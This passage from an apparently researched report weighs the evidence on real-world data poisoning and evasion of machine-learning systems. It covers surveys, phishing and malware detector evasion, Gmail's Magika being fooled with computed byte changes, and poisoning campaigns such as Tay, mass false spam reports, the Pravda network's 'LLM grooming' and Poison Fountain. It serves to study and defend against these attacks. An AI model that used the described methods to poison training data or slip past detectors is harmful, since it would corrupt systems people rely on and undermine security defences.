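In the 2022 survey, too, respondents rated poisoning as more relevant than the other attacks. However, Grosse and colleagues could not vary the order of the questions, and poisoning always came first. They suspected that respondents had grown tired by the time they reached the later attacks. Before naming any attack, the researchers had asked about the most pressing security challenges. Respondents mentioned poisoning seven times and conventional security problems, such as access control, 35 times.

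### Two cases among 139 practitioners

In the 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues also asked whether respondents had ever experienced a "circumvention" of their AI-based workflows, products or systems, and 24 of the 139 said they had. When asked to describe the most severe case, two (1.4% of all respondents) described poisoning and three described evasion. Six reported data breaches, and four reported conventional attacks, such as intruders using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The remaining nine wrote nothing, or too little to classify.

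One of the two reports of poisoning mentions only that systems had been "retrained to provide false outputs". In the other, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data would "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort", which made the models worse. The respondent believed that the employees felt threatened by automation.

Stalling only delays the work, but deliberately mislabelling data is a crude form of poisoning. The workers didn't need to know anything about the model or compute anything, because labelling the data was their job. Unlike the attacker in a clean-label attack, they controlled the labels and little else. They also stood to keep their jobs if the model failed, a motive that a threat model built around hackers could easily miss.

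The case fits the critics' description of a real attacker, but the only evidence for it is one sentence from an anonymous respondent. The respondent did not say how many labels were wrong, how the company found out, or how it distinguished sabotage from carelessness. The workers' motive is the respondent's interpretation.

Two cases may also be an undercount. Of the 24 respondents who had experienced a circumvention, 17 had experienced more than one, but they could describe only the worst one in the questionnaire. Some of the nine unclear replies could also concern poisoning. But a broader count would include some doubtful cases. In answer to a later question, one respondent reported poisoning in a penetration test, an authorized mock attack. Another described "something kind of like a poisoning attack", in which one very common family of malware had dominated the training data and made the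 model worse. That respondent blamed a badly configured filter rather than an attacker.

The sample also included about 35 academics without industry experience, who had less chance of seeing an attack on a company. If neither report came from an academic, the rate without them would be two in 104, or 1.9%.

### The survey that found 26%

IO, a company that sells a platform for managing information security and privacy compliance, reported a much higher figure in September 2025. It surveyed 3,001 cybersecurity and information security managers in the UK and the US for its third annual *State of Information Security Report*, and said that 26% of their organizations had "fallen victim to AI data poisoning in the past year". IO does not appear to have published a 2026 edition.

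The rate is 18 times that in the 2022 survey. A small sample can give a misleading result by chance, so the first thing to check is how far off 2 in 139 could be. Let p be the true rate in the population from which the respondents came. A standard method, the Wilson interval, keeps every value of p that satisfies:

> |2/139 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/139)

The left side is the distance between the observed rate and the true one. The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a random sample of 139. About 95% of random samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. The values of p that pass the test run from about 0.4% to 5.1%. The same calculation for IO's survey gives about 24% to 28%, far above that range.

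If the true rate had been 26% in both populations, about 36 of the 139 practitioners should have reported poisoning. The probability that two or fewer would do so is less than one in a trillion. Even if Grosse and colleagues had misclassified the replies and all 24 circumventions were poisoning, the rate would have been 17%, still below 26%.

This calculation treats both samples as random, which they were not. It rules out chance but no other source of error, and the two surveys differed in almost every other respect.

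| | Grosse and colleagues (2022) | IO (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 139 machine-learning practitioners from at least 26 countries | 3,001 security managers in the UK and the US |
| Period | Any time in the past | The past year |
| Evidence of poisoning | Respondents' own descriptions, which the researchers classified | Respondents' statements that it had happened |
| Reported poisoning | 1.4% | 26% |

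### Did attacks become more common?

Companies adopted AI quickly in the three years between the two publications. More models give attackers more targets, so part of the difference could be real. But the 2022 respondents could report anything that had ever happened to them, while IO's figure covers a single year. For growth alone to explain the gap, poisoning in one year would have to be at least five times as common as it had been over the 2022 respondents' whole careers, even at the top of the interval.

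Grosse and colleagues asked about incidents again in the 2023 survey. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) then combined earlier reports with newly collected ones and counted 32 AI security incidents of all kinds. If 26% of the 271 respondents in 2023 had experienced poisoning, that survey alone could have supplied about 70 cases. The lower count is weak evidence against a rapid rise in poisoning before mid-2023, and it doesn't cover the two years that followed.

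The access figures also make a rate of 26% hard to accept. In 2023, at most about six in ten of the respondents who answered the question took any training data from public sources. If that was still true in 2025, and attacks came only through those sources, more than four in ten of the companies using public data would have had to suffer and notice an attack within a year. Insiders and intruders could account for some cases. But a general survey of security managers probably also includes organizations that do not train models, so the reported attacks would have to come from even fewer companies.

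### Did the surveys reach different people?

Security managers may hear about incidents that machine-learning engineers don't. They may also answer on behalf of a whole organization, while engineers answer only for the systems they know. This could matter a great deal in a large company. If each of a company's 21 machine-learning teams independently had a 1.4% chance of having seen poisoning, the chance that at least one had seen it would be 1 − 0.986²¹, or about 26%.

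Few organizations have that many teams, however. This explanation also predicts that employees of larger organizations would report more attacks, and the 2022 data do not show this. About a third of the respondents worked at organizations with more than 500 employees, but Grosse and colleagues found no relationship between an organization's size and the number of circumventions its employees reported. Respondents from IT security companies did not report more circumventions either. The researchers could have missed a modest effect, though, because the sample included so few incidents.

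Managers might also be less accurate because they work less closely with the models. An engineer who sees a model get worse can inspect the training data, while a manager may know only that something went wrong with an AI system and that a colleague called it poisoning.

### Did respondents mean the same thing by poisoning?

Respondents to the 2022 survey had to recall an incident and describe it in their own words, and two researchers then classified it. More people say yes when asked directly whether they have suffered data poisoning, because they are given the term and decide for themselves what it covers.

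Practitioners often mix up attacks on machine learning with ordinary security threats. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) quotes an earlier interview study of small companies, which found that the boundaries between the two "were often unclear" among participants. The replies to the 2022 survey show the same confusion. Respondents who said that someone had circumvented their AI systems described botnets and stolen computing power, and two who reported errors in self-driving cars doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

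Grosse and colleagues also included an invented attack in their questionnaire to check whether respondents understood what they were reading. In this attack, a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it as much less relevant than the real attacks, but some still expressed high concern about it. This suggests that some respondents may also believe, wrongly, that they have been attacked.

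Descriptions of IO's finding differ. IO writes of organizations that have "fallen victim" to hackers who corrupt training data. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* defines such an attack as an attempt to interfere with the training data, which would include failed attempts. A broad reading could also include a corrupted database, a mislabelled batch of data, or a chatbot that repeated false information from a web page. The last is retrieval manipulation, not poisoning.

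If the true rate of poisoning were 2%, about a quarter of the organizations that had not suffered it would have to report it by mistake to produce IO's result. That is a lot of mistakes, but it is possible if many respondents used a loose definition. Surveys tend to overestimate rare events because most respondents have not experienced them, so even a small rate of wrong "yes" answers adds far more false cases than an equally small rate of wrong "no" answers removes real ones.

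Another figure from the same series suggests that its results can change a lot in a short time. SC Media's *AI data poisoning prevalence examined* (2025) reports that the share of organizations with deepfake-related attacks fell from 33% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. Attacks may have declined by that much, but a change in the sample, the question or what respondents count as a deepfake attack could also explain the drop.

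### Did the sponsor's interests matter?

IO benefits commercially when companies take threats to their AI systems seriously. In its press release, IO presents the finding as a warning that US businesses are "already under threat from weaponized artificial intelligence". Sam Peters, its chief product officer, told TechInformed that attackers now aimed to "pollute" data instead of stealing it.

This interest does not show that IO invented or altered anything. A sponsor can influence a result more subtly, by choosing which threats to ask about, how broadly to define them, and which percentages to put in the headline. Grosse and her co-authors, as academics who study attacks on machine learning, would also have had reason to welcome a high number of incidents. They reported a low number, so their interests are unlikely to have inflated it.

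The most plausible explanation for the gap is that the surveys measured different things. Grosse and colleagues applied a strict test, counting only cases that an expert could recognize as poisoning from a short description. IO counted organizations whose managers believed that poisoning had happened. Growth in attacks and the choice of respondents may have widened the gap, but there is little evidence for either. Poisoning that practitioners noticed and could describe was rare in 2022, and IO's survey does not reliably show that it hit a quarter of organizations in 2025.

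### What self-reports cannot show

None of these researchers asked how an attacker had made the poison. Even if the 26% figure were accurate, the poisons could all have been crude, all optimized, or any mix of the two. The labelling sabotage is the only incident in these surveys described in enough detail to tell which kind was used, and that poison was crude.

Respondents can report only the attacks they noticed, and they seem to have little idea how many they miss. In the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to notice an attack on their AI systems, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers formed a bell curve around 50, and the researchers judged them too uninformative to use.

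The reports are also anonymous, which encourages respondents to be frank but prevents anyone from checking what they say. No one can ask the company with the sabotaged labels for its data, or find out whether two respondents described the same event.

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, note that most incident databases rely on media articles instead of reports from the companies involved. They expect better records when laws such as the EU's AI Act make reporting mandatory. They propose a standard form that separates the incident from the weakness behind it and includes the type of model, the source of the weakness and the kind of attack it allows. Their definition of an AI security incident requires actual harm, such as property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a company that merely suspected an attempt to poison its data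 would have nothing to report.

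## How do attackers treat machine-learning systems that are in use?

In the paper that grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar, Apruzzese and colleagues examined attacks and defences directly instead of surveying companies. Four of the six authors worked at companies. Their main evidence comes from a commercial phishing detector, Facebook's defences against spam, and a contest in fooling detectors. All three cases concern evasion, so they provide only indirect evidence about poisoning.

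The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public record that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These low counts are weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a scam page that gets past a filter seldom makes the news.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

A phishing page imitates a real web page, such as a bank's login page, to steal passwords. The detector in the first case, a security company's product, uses several image classifiers to check a page for things like familiar logos and login forms, then gives the page a score. The system blocks or allows the page automatically if the score is clear. Otherwise, human analysts decide, and the system learns from their decisions.

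Apruzzese and colleagues concentrated on the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most. In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174. Two of the researchers looked through the screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100, after viewing about 4,600. The pages they discarded had produced uncertain results because they looked unlike anything in the detector's training data, for example because they showed a new logo.

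The 100 candidates contained these tricks:

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. One trick was to misspell a word, as on a page that asked for a "Passwrd". Many of the tricks stop software from reading the text in an image, and phishers have used them for decades.

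The case shows that crude tricks can still confuse a modern commercial detector. It is much weaker evidence that nobody used computed ones, because analysts received only the pages that left the detector uncertain. The detector would have confidently allowed a well-optimized page, so that page would not have been in the sample. The researchers also picked their candidates by eye, and a person may not see faint computed noise in a screenshot.

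Apruzzese and colleagues also pointed out that you can seldom tell from a finished page how someone made it. An attacker could have blurred a logo by guesswork or with an algorithm, and they thought only the attacker could know for certain which. They considered guessing the more sensible explanation, since the tricks take little effort and they work. But although their paper is titled "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", their answer to whether real attackers do was "We cannot prove it (yet)", and they called for better forensic methods.

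A phishing page also has to fool a person. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed screenshots of real and fake pages to 470 people, half of whom saw some of the pages from this sample. People recognized those pages as fake more easily than ordinary phishing pages. Crude tricks can therefore lose an attacker some victims, which gives attackers a reason to want subtler ones.

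But subtler tricks don't have to involve gradients. Yuan and colleagues also made four simple kinds of change to phishing pages, such as adding a background image, and kept the pages that evaded a detector they had built. Only the pages with added typos were clearly easier for participants to spot. They knew the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than most victims.

### Spam on Facebook

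Research papers often model a spam filter as one classifier that reads a post and immediately accepts or rejects it. Apruzzese and colleagues, who included Facebook's David Freeman, described a system with four layers:

- **Automation:** Facebook looks for bots and scripts, including those that send many test posts in a short time.
- **Access:** It checks for fake accounts, hijacked accounts and stolen login tokens.
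- **Activity:** It compares an account's behaviour, such as how fast it posts and whom it contacts, with that of ordinary users.
- **Application:** It examines the content itself for things like nudity and hate speech. The deep-learning models that researchers usually attack are mostly in this layer.

A spammer has to get past all four layers. If Facebook blocks a post, the spammer usually can't tell which layer caught it. Facebook may remove the post, ban the account, ask the user to prove they are human, or wait. It may also respond differently to the same post another time. An attacker who tests the classifier to learn how it works gets little reliable information.

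Spammers also have to post in bulk, because few people buy counterfeit sunglasses from a spam post and each post earns very little. The outer layers are best at detecting bulk posting. A patient spammer who imitates an ordinary user is harder to catch, but rarely earns enough to justify the effort, and Facebook can tolerate missing a few.

This case shows why computing an attack on one classifier may achieve little. But it is a description of Facebook's defences, with no count of what attackers did, so we can't tell from it how often anyone tried such an attack.

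### A contest with seven detectors

In the 2021 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC), contestants received the code of ten phishing pages. They had to edit it so that seven detectors each gave a phishing probability below 10%, without changing how the pages looked. Contestants could not inspect the detectors but could see the probabilities. Four teams got a perfect score, and the organizers ranked them by how few queries they had sent.

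| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of the field, such as how web pages work. The winners were two scientists from the security company Kaspersky. The third-place contestant worked alone and finished a month earlier, so the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. But the dates are only a rough measure of effort, because nobody recorded the hours each team worked.

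The rules also influenced the choice of method. The winners said they first considered training surrogate models on the detectors' outputs, but gave up the idea when they saw how few queries the leader had used. Apruzzese and colleagues doubted parts of this account, but thought the winners might have trained surrogates if the scoreboard had been secret. The fourth-place team probably automated its attack, which would have taken many queries and little human work. Someone who can query a detector freely may prefer an automated attack to expert guessing.

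Simple methods also did well in the 2020 contest, where contestants tried to get 50 malicious programs past malware detectors. The winners hid each program inside another file, and all 50 got past every detector. One of those detectors had won the contest's defence round and stopped 77% of the programs that contestants submitted.

Both contests show that experts can beat some detectors without using gradients. But the contestants were competing for a ranking, so criminals might choose different methods.

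### What researchers were studying

To compare these cases with academic work, Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 78 covered only deep learning, although companies also use simpler models. While 63% used images for testing, only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. About 20% included experiments on a real system.

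Only three of the 88 papers gave the cost of an attack in money. One attack needed a projector, and some suitable projectors cost a few hundred dollars. The other two papers priced the queries to commercial services at a few dollars. None of the 88 measured the cost of human work, which, judging by the contest, can be the largest part.

Eighteen of the 88 papers were mainly about poisoning, including 11 of the 41 from 2021. Apruzzese and colleagues suspected the increase was a response to the Microsoft survey in which companies ranked poisoning as their greatest concern. They list only one of the 18, an attack on a code-completion tool, as an experiment on a system in real use. The complaint about unrealistic tests therefore applies at least as much to poisoning as to evasion.

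The audit excludes federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in their updates. This omission matters for poisoning because participants normally receive the current model, so a malicious participant can compute gradients without having to steal it.

### Threat models for whole systems

Apruzzese and colleagues recommended that threat models cover the whole system, including what the attacker knows about each part and can do to it. An attacker who knows every parameter of Facebook's nudity classifier but nothing about the other layers of the system has only limited knowledge. For poisoning, the researchers wanted threat models to include the parts of the system that collect training data. A paper on gradient matching, for example, would have to explain how the altered images get into the dataset as well as what they do once there.

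Apruzzese and colleagues also wanted threat models to include costs. A designer would compare an attack's cost with the attacker's gain to judge how likely the attack is, then consider the possible damage and build a defence only if the risk justified the expense. The researchers suggested estimating human effort from the time it took to write the attack's code, but admitted that this measure is imperfect.

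They also warn about papers that give the attacker little knowledge but a sophisticated method. Such an attack can look realistic because its assumptions are modest, but it makes little sense if a simpler method would achieve the same goal. On this view, computing a poison on a surrogate model reduces how much the attacker must know about the target but doesn't explain why they would choose that method.

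Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, thought the expensive part of a sophisticated attack was building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no common pattern for defenders to recognize, rather than the computing. Apruzzese and colleagues quote him as writing that "the optimization for an adversarial ex. is not the expensive part".

Despite the paper's title, Apruzzese and colleagues considered it appropriate for researchers to study worst-case attackers with perfect knowledge. They thought it equally reasonable for companies with limited budgets to deal with common threats first.

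### Later evidence from phishing

More recent studies also found simple methods. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined 386 real phishing emails for ten ways of disguising text. Emails that put their text in an image or encoded it in Base64 tended to get lower spam scores. Those with faulty HTML tended to get higher scores, so some disguises may backfire. These correlations come from one filter set-up. The study counted only ten known techniques, so it could not have discovered a computed one.

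Other phishers hide the phishing page from the detector, so they don't need to fool its model. *PhishLumos* (2025), a paper on a phishing-detection system, used addresses that Japan's national cyber incident team had verified between January 2023 and March 2025. Automated tools often failed to retrieve the phishing content. Some sites showed scanners a harmless page, redirected them or blocked them. Others could not be reached, though some of these may have closed. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026) also warns that some ready-made phishing kits recognize scanners and show them a blander page.

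Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, offer a reason why easy changes work so well. They calculated the least effort needed to evade four types of classifier and found that a few easy edits were typically enough for all four. They assumed how difficult each edit would be instead of observing attackers, but the result suggests that a better classifier helps little if it relies on features that phishers can easily change.

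None of these studies identified an attacker who used gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is no concrete evidence of such an attacker against systems that detect network intrusions, but it cites earlier work for this and adds no new observations.

### When computing is the easier way

Discussing the claim in the title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) agreed in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that there were very few cases of real attackers using gradients to harm a working system. The usual explanation, they wrote, is that such attacks are rarely the easiest way to reach the goal. They then described a system where such an attack was easier than the alternatives.

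Gmail checks attachments in stages. After a quick scan for known malware, a model called Magika identifies the file type and helps send the file to the right specialized scanner. Disguising malware well enough to fool that scanner is laborious. Nasr and colleagues instead used a gradient-based method to change a few bytes so that Magika misidentified the file and the wrong scanner examined it. Magika misidentified the file in 90% of cases, and they showed that malware could get through the entire system this way.

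The attack was easy because Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same parameters as the public version. Anyone could therefore get white-box access, which is often the least realistic assumption in this research. The extra layer also helped the attacker because it was easier to fool than the scanner behind it. Google has since deployed a stronger version, which the attack fooled only 20% of the time, even when it changed about four times as many bytes.

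Most of the researchers worked at Google, and they had Gmail's permission, so this was not a real attack. But it shows that attackers' preference for simple methods depends on the system. The same reasoning applies to feature collision when a company fine-tunes a public model.

### Which conclusions carry over to poisoning?

Apruzzese and colleagues observed that a real attacker doesn't want to poison a dataset for its own sake, but may do it to get past a detector. A phisher who can already get past the detector by blurring a logo has no reason to poison its training data and wait for it to be retrained. Their evidence therefore suggests that poisoning of any kind should be rare among attackers who only want to get their own material through.

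This is much weaker evidence about people with other goals. Evaders can change only their own inputs, so a business that wants a rival's newsletter to go to junk cannot blur or misspell its contents. The employees who sabotaged labels to protect their jobs wanted the model itself to fail. Attackers like these have to choose between crude and optimized poisons, and none of the three cases compares the two.

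The argument about effort applies only partly to data poisoning. Poisoners also have reason to choose the easiest method that works, and a crude poison is easier to make. But getting the poison into the dataset may take more work than making it. If optimization reduces the number of examples needed, it could make the whole attack easier. Optimizing a phishing page doesn't save work in this way, because the phisher still has to get one page through.

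Poor feedback is an even greater problem for poisoners than for spammers. The MLSEC contestants saw a new score after every change, but a poisoner learns nothing until the victim retrains the model, and perhaps not even then. This makes trial and error impractical, so poisoning is harder whether the attacker guesses which changes to make or computes them.

The layered defences that make crude evasion attractive could make crude poisoning harder. A phisher fails if the analysts catch the page, but a poisoner may want them to see it, because the phishing detector learns from their decisions. The analysts choose the label, so the poisoner cannot simply supply a wrong one and would need a poison that works with correct labels, like the junk mail full of business words or the altered photo of a dog. Defences against bulk activity, such as Facebook's outer layers, could also stop mass false reports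 more easily than a few carefully computed examples.

Poisoning is also harder to observe than evasion. An analyst can examine an evasive page on its own, and the phishing detector flagged thousands of doubtful ones. A poisoned example may have a correct label and sit among millions of ordinary ones. If researchers cannot prove how someone made a phishing page they can examine, the lack of known optimized poisons is even weaker evidence that nobody has used one.

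## What have real people done to poison training data?

People have tried to corrupt what machine-learning systems learn since at least the early 2000s. The best-known attempts have all been crude, except for some artists' tools that compute changes to the artwork. To establish that an attempt worked, an investigator has to show that the planted material got into a training set and that it changed how the model trained on it behaved. Outsiders can seldom show either, because companies keep their data and models private.

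Many reports of "AI poisoning" also describe retrieval manipulation, where the developer may never have trained a model on the false material.

| Date | Case | Who acted | Did a model's training change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | Padded spam | Spammers | Yes in researchers' tests, but nobody measured it in everyday use |
| 2016 | Microsoft's chatbot Tay | Users of the message board 4chan | Probably |
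| 2017–18 | False reports to Gmail | Organized spammers | Unknown |
| 2020 | Altered malware on VirusTotal | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2024–25 | Pravda network | Operators of pro-Russian websites | Unproven |
| 2026 | Poison Fountain | Anonymous activists | Unknown |
| 2026 | r/poison | Reddit users | No evidence |

### Spam padded with ordinary words

In the early 2000s, as filters that count words became popular, spammers began to pad their messages with random words or passages of ordinary text. They only needed to know that such filters existed. The padding took almost no extra effort, because software was already producing and sending the mail.

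A spam message padded with ordinary words could affect a filter twice. When it arrived, those words might make it look legitimate, which is evasion. If the recipient then reported it as spam, it poisoned the filter, whether or not the spammer intended that. Nobody could tell from the padding alone which effect the spammer wanted, but evasion is more likely because it gets the message delivered.

Researchers tested both effects. In 2004 John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, added random words to a short spam message and found that only 0.04% of the altered copies got through. That same year, Stern, Mason and Shepherd at Dalhousie University added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. The share of messages marked as spam that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. The filter had learned to associate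 common words with spam and was rejecting more legitimate mail.

In 2005 Lowd and Meek found that spammers could get past a filter by padding their messages with words that are especially common in legitimate mail. Retraining the filter stopped this, even when the new training data included the padded messages. Training on padded spam mostly caused recipients to lose real mail and did little to get later spam delivered, a result spammers had no obvious reason to want. These findings all come from researchers' tests, which show what padding could do to a filter. Nobody knows how many filters in everyday use it damaged.

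### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter, on 23 March 2016. It withdrew Tay within 24 hours, after the chatbot began posting racist and abusive messages. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a US nonprofit's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, attributes the attack on Tay to users of 4chan.

According to MITRE, Tay used its conversations with Twitter users as training data. The attackers agreed to feed it offensive language, partly through its "repeat after me" command. Each attacker needed only a Twitter account, some time, and the knowledge that Tay learned from conversations. Unlike most poisoners, they could see the results immediately.

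Tay repeated messages on command, which makes the case hard to interpret. Those messages are not evidence of poisoning, because a program with fixed parameters could repeat them too. The evidence for poisoning is MITRE's report that Tay also used offensive language unprompted with people who had no part in the attack. Microsoft confirmed that there had been a coordinated attack and apologized. But outsiders have mainly Tay's tweets, without the model or its training data, so they cannot tell how many of the offensive messages came from learning.

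Tay was probably poisoned, but it was an unusually easy target. It learned from strangers within hours, and Microsoft did not filter out the harmful material. A company that collects and cleans its data before training a model gives attackers much less opportunity.

### False reports to Gmail

Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on online abuse, described a more deliberate tactic in a 2018 blog post, *Attacks against Machine Learning*. Bursztein wrote that some of the most advanced groups of spammers regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Between late November 2017 and early 2018, Google saw at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's filter this way.

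This is label flipping, and the spammers only needed to know that the filter learns from users' reports. The accounts are probably the main expense, since one user's reports would hardly affect a filter that learns from so many people. How much the groups spent is unknown.

False reports matter only if the filter learns from them, so retrieval can't explain these attempts, and they are good evidence that real attackers try to poison training data. They also suggest that people who only want to get their own material through can have a reason to do this. Blurring a logo gets one phishing page past a detector, but shifting the filter could help every message a spammer sends until Google corrects it. That may be worth a lot of effort to a group that sends spam in bulk for years.

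Bursztein described these as attempts and did not report how much extra spam reached users, so it is unclear whether they succeeded. The evidence comes from Google's own records, which outsiders cannot check, but Google was well placed to notice a sudden flood of reports and had little to gain by inventing one.

The case supports the critics' complaint about motive. Capable groups with money at stake chose mass false reports over computed poisons. But Google noticed them because the number of reports rose suddenly. If another group had sent Gmail a few dozen carefully computed emails, they would not have caused such a rise.

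Bursztein's advice to defenders also focused on volume. He recommended preventing any small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large share of the training data. This makes crude poisoning harder because the attacker needs more accounts. He also recommended comparing each newly trained model with the previous one before releasing it.

### Altered malware on VirusTotal

In a case that MITRE dates to 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. They traced the rise to a large number of files that someone had uploaded within a short time to a popular virus-sharing platform. MITRE identifies the platform as VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus products and shares the results with security companies.

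The files contained equivalent text, their code was between 74% and 98% similar, and they all had the same compile time, the recorded time when a program was built. The researchers concluded that someone had used a freely available tool to repeatedly rewrite the code of a real piece of ransomware. Most of the resulting files did not run, but several antivirus companies still classified them as members of the ransomware family.

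The uploader didn't need access to any company's systems or control over the labels. The free tool rewrote code by fixed rules and didn't optimize its changes against a detector, so any poison it produced was crude.

MITRE states that the files poisoned the data that machine-learning models used to recognize this ransomware, but the evidence for this is thin. MITRE's entry cites no published report, identifies no model and reports no measured change in what any detector caught. The rise in reports and the matching files are good evidence that someone polluted a shared source of data, but antivirus companies could have removed the files before training any models.

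The uploader's motive is also unknown. They may have wanted detectors to learn from broken files and get worse at recognizing working ones. They might equally have been testing which variants the antivirus products would miss, which is evasion, and any damage to training data would have been a side effect.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, described 193 of the network's sites in a February 2024 report. The sites copied almost all their content from Russian social media accounts, news agencies and official websites, and the copying was largely automated.

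A year later, the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites were hard for people to use and lacked basic features such as a search function. The group suggested that the operators might be publishing for the programs that collect text for AI developers, a practice it called "LLM grooming". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The group could not establish the operators' intentions from the sites' design, and it also considered other explanations, such as an attempt to flood the internet with the same messages.

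If the operators do want to influence language models, they need to know little more than that developers train models on text from the web, which is common knowledge. The network's costs are not public, but copying and translating articles automatically is cheap compared with writing them.

The dispute over its effect began in March 2025, when NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots. NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and asked each chatbot about each claim in three ways, which gave 450 responses. About a third of the responses repeated the false claim. In 56 responses, the chatbot linked to one of the network's articles that contained a false claim.

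Those 56 links are good evidence of retrieval manipulation, because a chatbot that gives a working link to a recent article most likely found it through a web search. They don't show that any developer trained a model on the network's articles. Even if all 56 came from responses that repeated a false claim, about 95 other responses repeated one without linking to the network. Training on the network's articles could explain some of these, but the chatbot could also have looked up a page without citing it. Or it could have learned the claim from the Russian news agencies and social media accounts that the network copies, in which case it would have given the same answer without the network.

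The way NewsGuard asked its questions also matters. Some were neutral, some assumed the claim was true, and some were written as if from a person who wanted help spreading it. The last two kinds are reasonable tests of how a chatbot handles misuse, but they do not show how often an ordinary user would receive the network's propaganda.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a much lower estimate in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025). They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to websites linked to the Kremlin. The chatbots tended to refer to these websites when asked about obscure claims that few reliable sources had covered, a gap the researchers call a data void. They argue that the chatbots cited the network because a search turned up little else, and that the results can be explained without manipulation of the models.

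The two studies' results may differ because of the questions they used. NewsGuard picked claims that the network was known to have spread, which is where a data void is most likely. The later study used a different set of questions and found fewer problems. Both studies examined chatbots' answers, and a chatbot with web access can repeat a claim either because it was in the training data or because it came up in a search.

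Researchers could test whether a chatbot got a false claim from web search or from training by turning off search and asking again. If the claim disappeared, it probably came from search. If it remained, the model had probably learned it in training, though the test wouldn't identify the source. Dates can also help, because a chatbot that repeats a story from last week cannot have learned it from training data collected last year.

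The network may still have affected training. If a developer collected 10 billion web pages (an invented total), including all 3.6 million articles the network published in one year, those articles would make up 0.036% of the data. But a model learns about an obscure claim from the few pages that mention it, and the network might have written most of those, so the poisoning rate for that topic could be above 50%. As well as making retrieval manipulation easier, data voids could therefore make poisoning easier if the articles get through the developer's filtering.

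### Poison Fountain

In January 2026, a group of activists announced that they wanted to poison AI models. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the project's website calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and states an intention "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The activists think regulation alone cannot stop the technology because it has already spread around the world.

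The activists behind Poison Fountain supply a stream of corrupted material and ask website owners to place it where programs that gather training data will find it but ordinary visitors will not. Much of it is code with logical errors and other bugs. A model trained on enough of this code might write worse code.

Website owners can take part with little effort and without knowing anything about a particular model. The people who prepare the material need some skill, but nothing in Landymore's description suggests that they optimize it against a model. The poison appears to be crude and produced in large quantities.

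An unnamed member told the technology news site *The Register* that participants worked for major US AI companies. If so, they may know how those companies collect and filter their data, which would be an advantage. However, that member is the only source for the claim, and the published method would need no inside knowledge.

The activists want to make models worse in general, which is difficult because such attacks usually need a large share of the training data. If 10,000 website owners joined and a developer collected 1,000 corrupted pages from each, this would add 10 million pages to the hypothetical collection of 10 billion, or 0.1%. The web already contains a great deal of faulty code, so a developer who wants a good programming model has reason to filter it anyway. Code is also easier to check than most writing, because a developer can run it to see whether it works.

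When Poison Fountain began, Landymore wrote that nobody knew how many websites would take part or whether AI companies could easily remove the material. There is still no public evidence that the project has damaged a model. A developer who found the material in its training data might prefer not to announce it, and users who noticed that a model wrote bad code couldn't trace this to Poison Fountain.

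### r/poison and the false report in DuckDuckGo

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August 2026, describes a growing online movement whose members hope to feed future AI systems so much bad information that people stop finding them useful.

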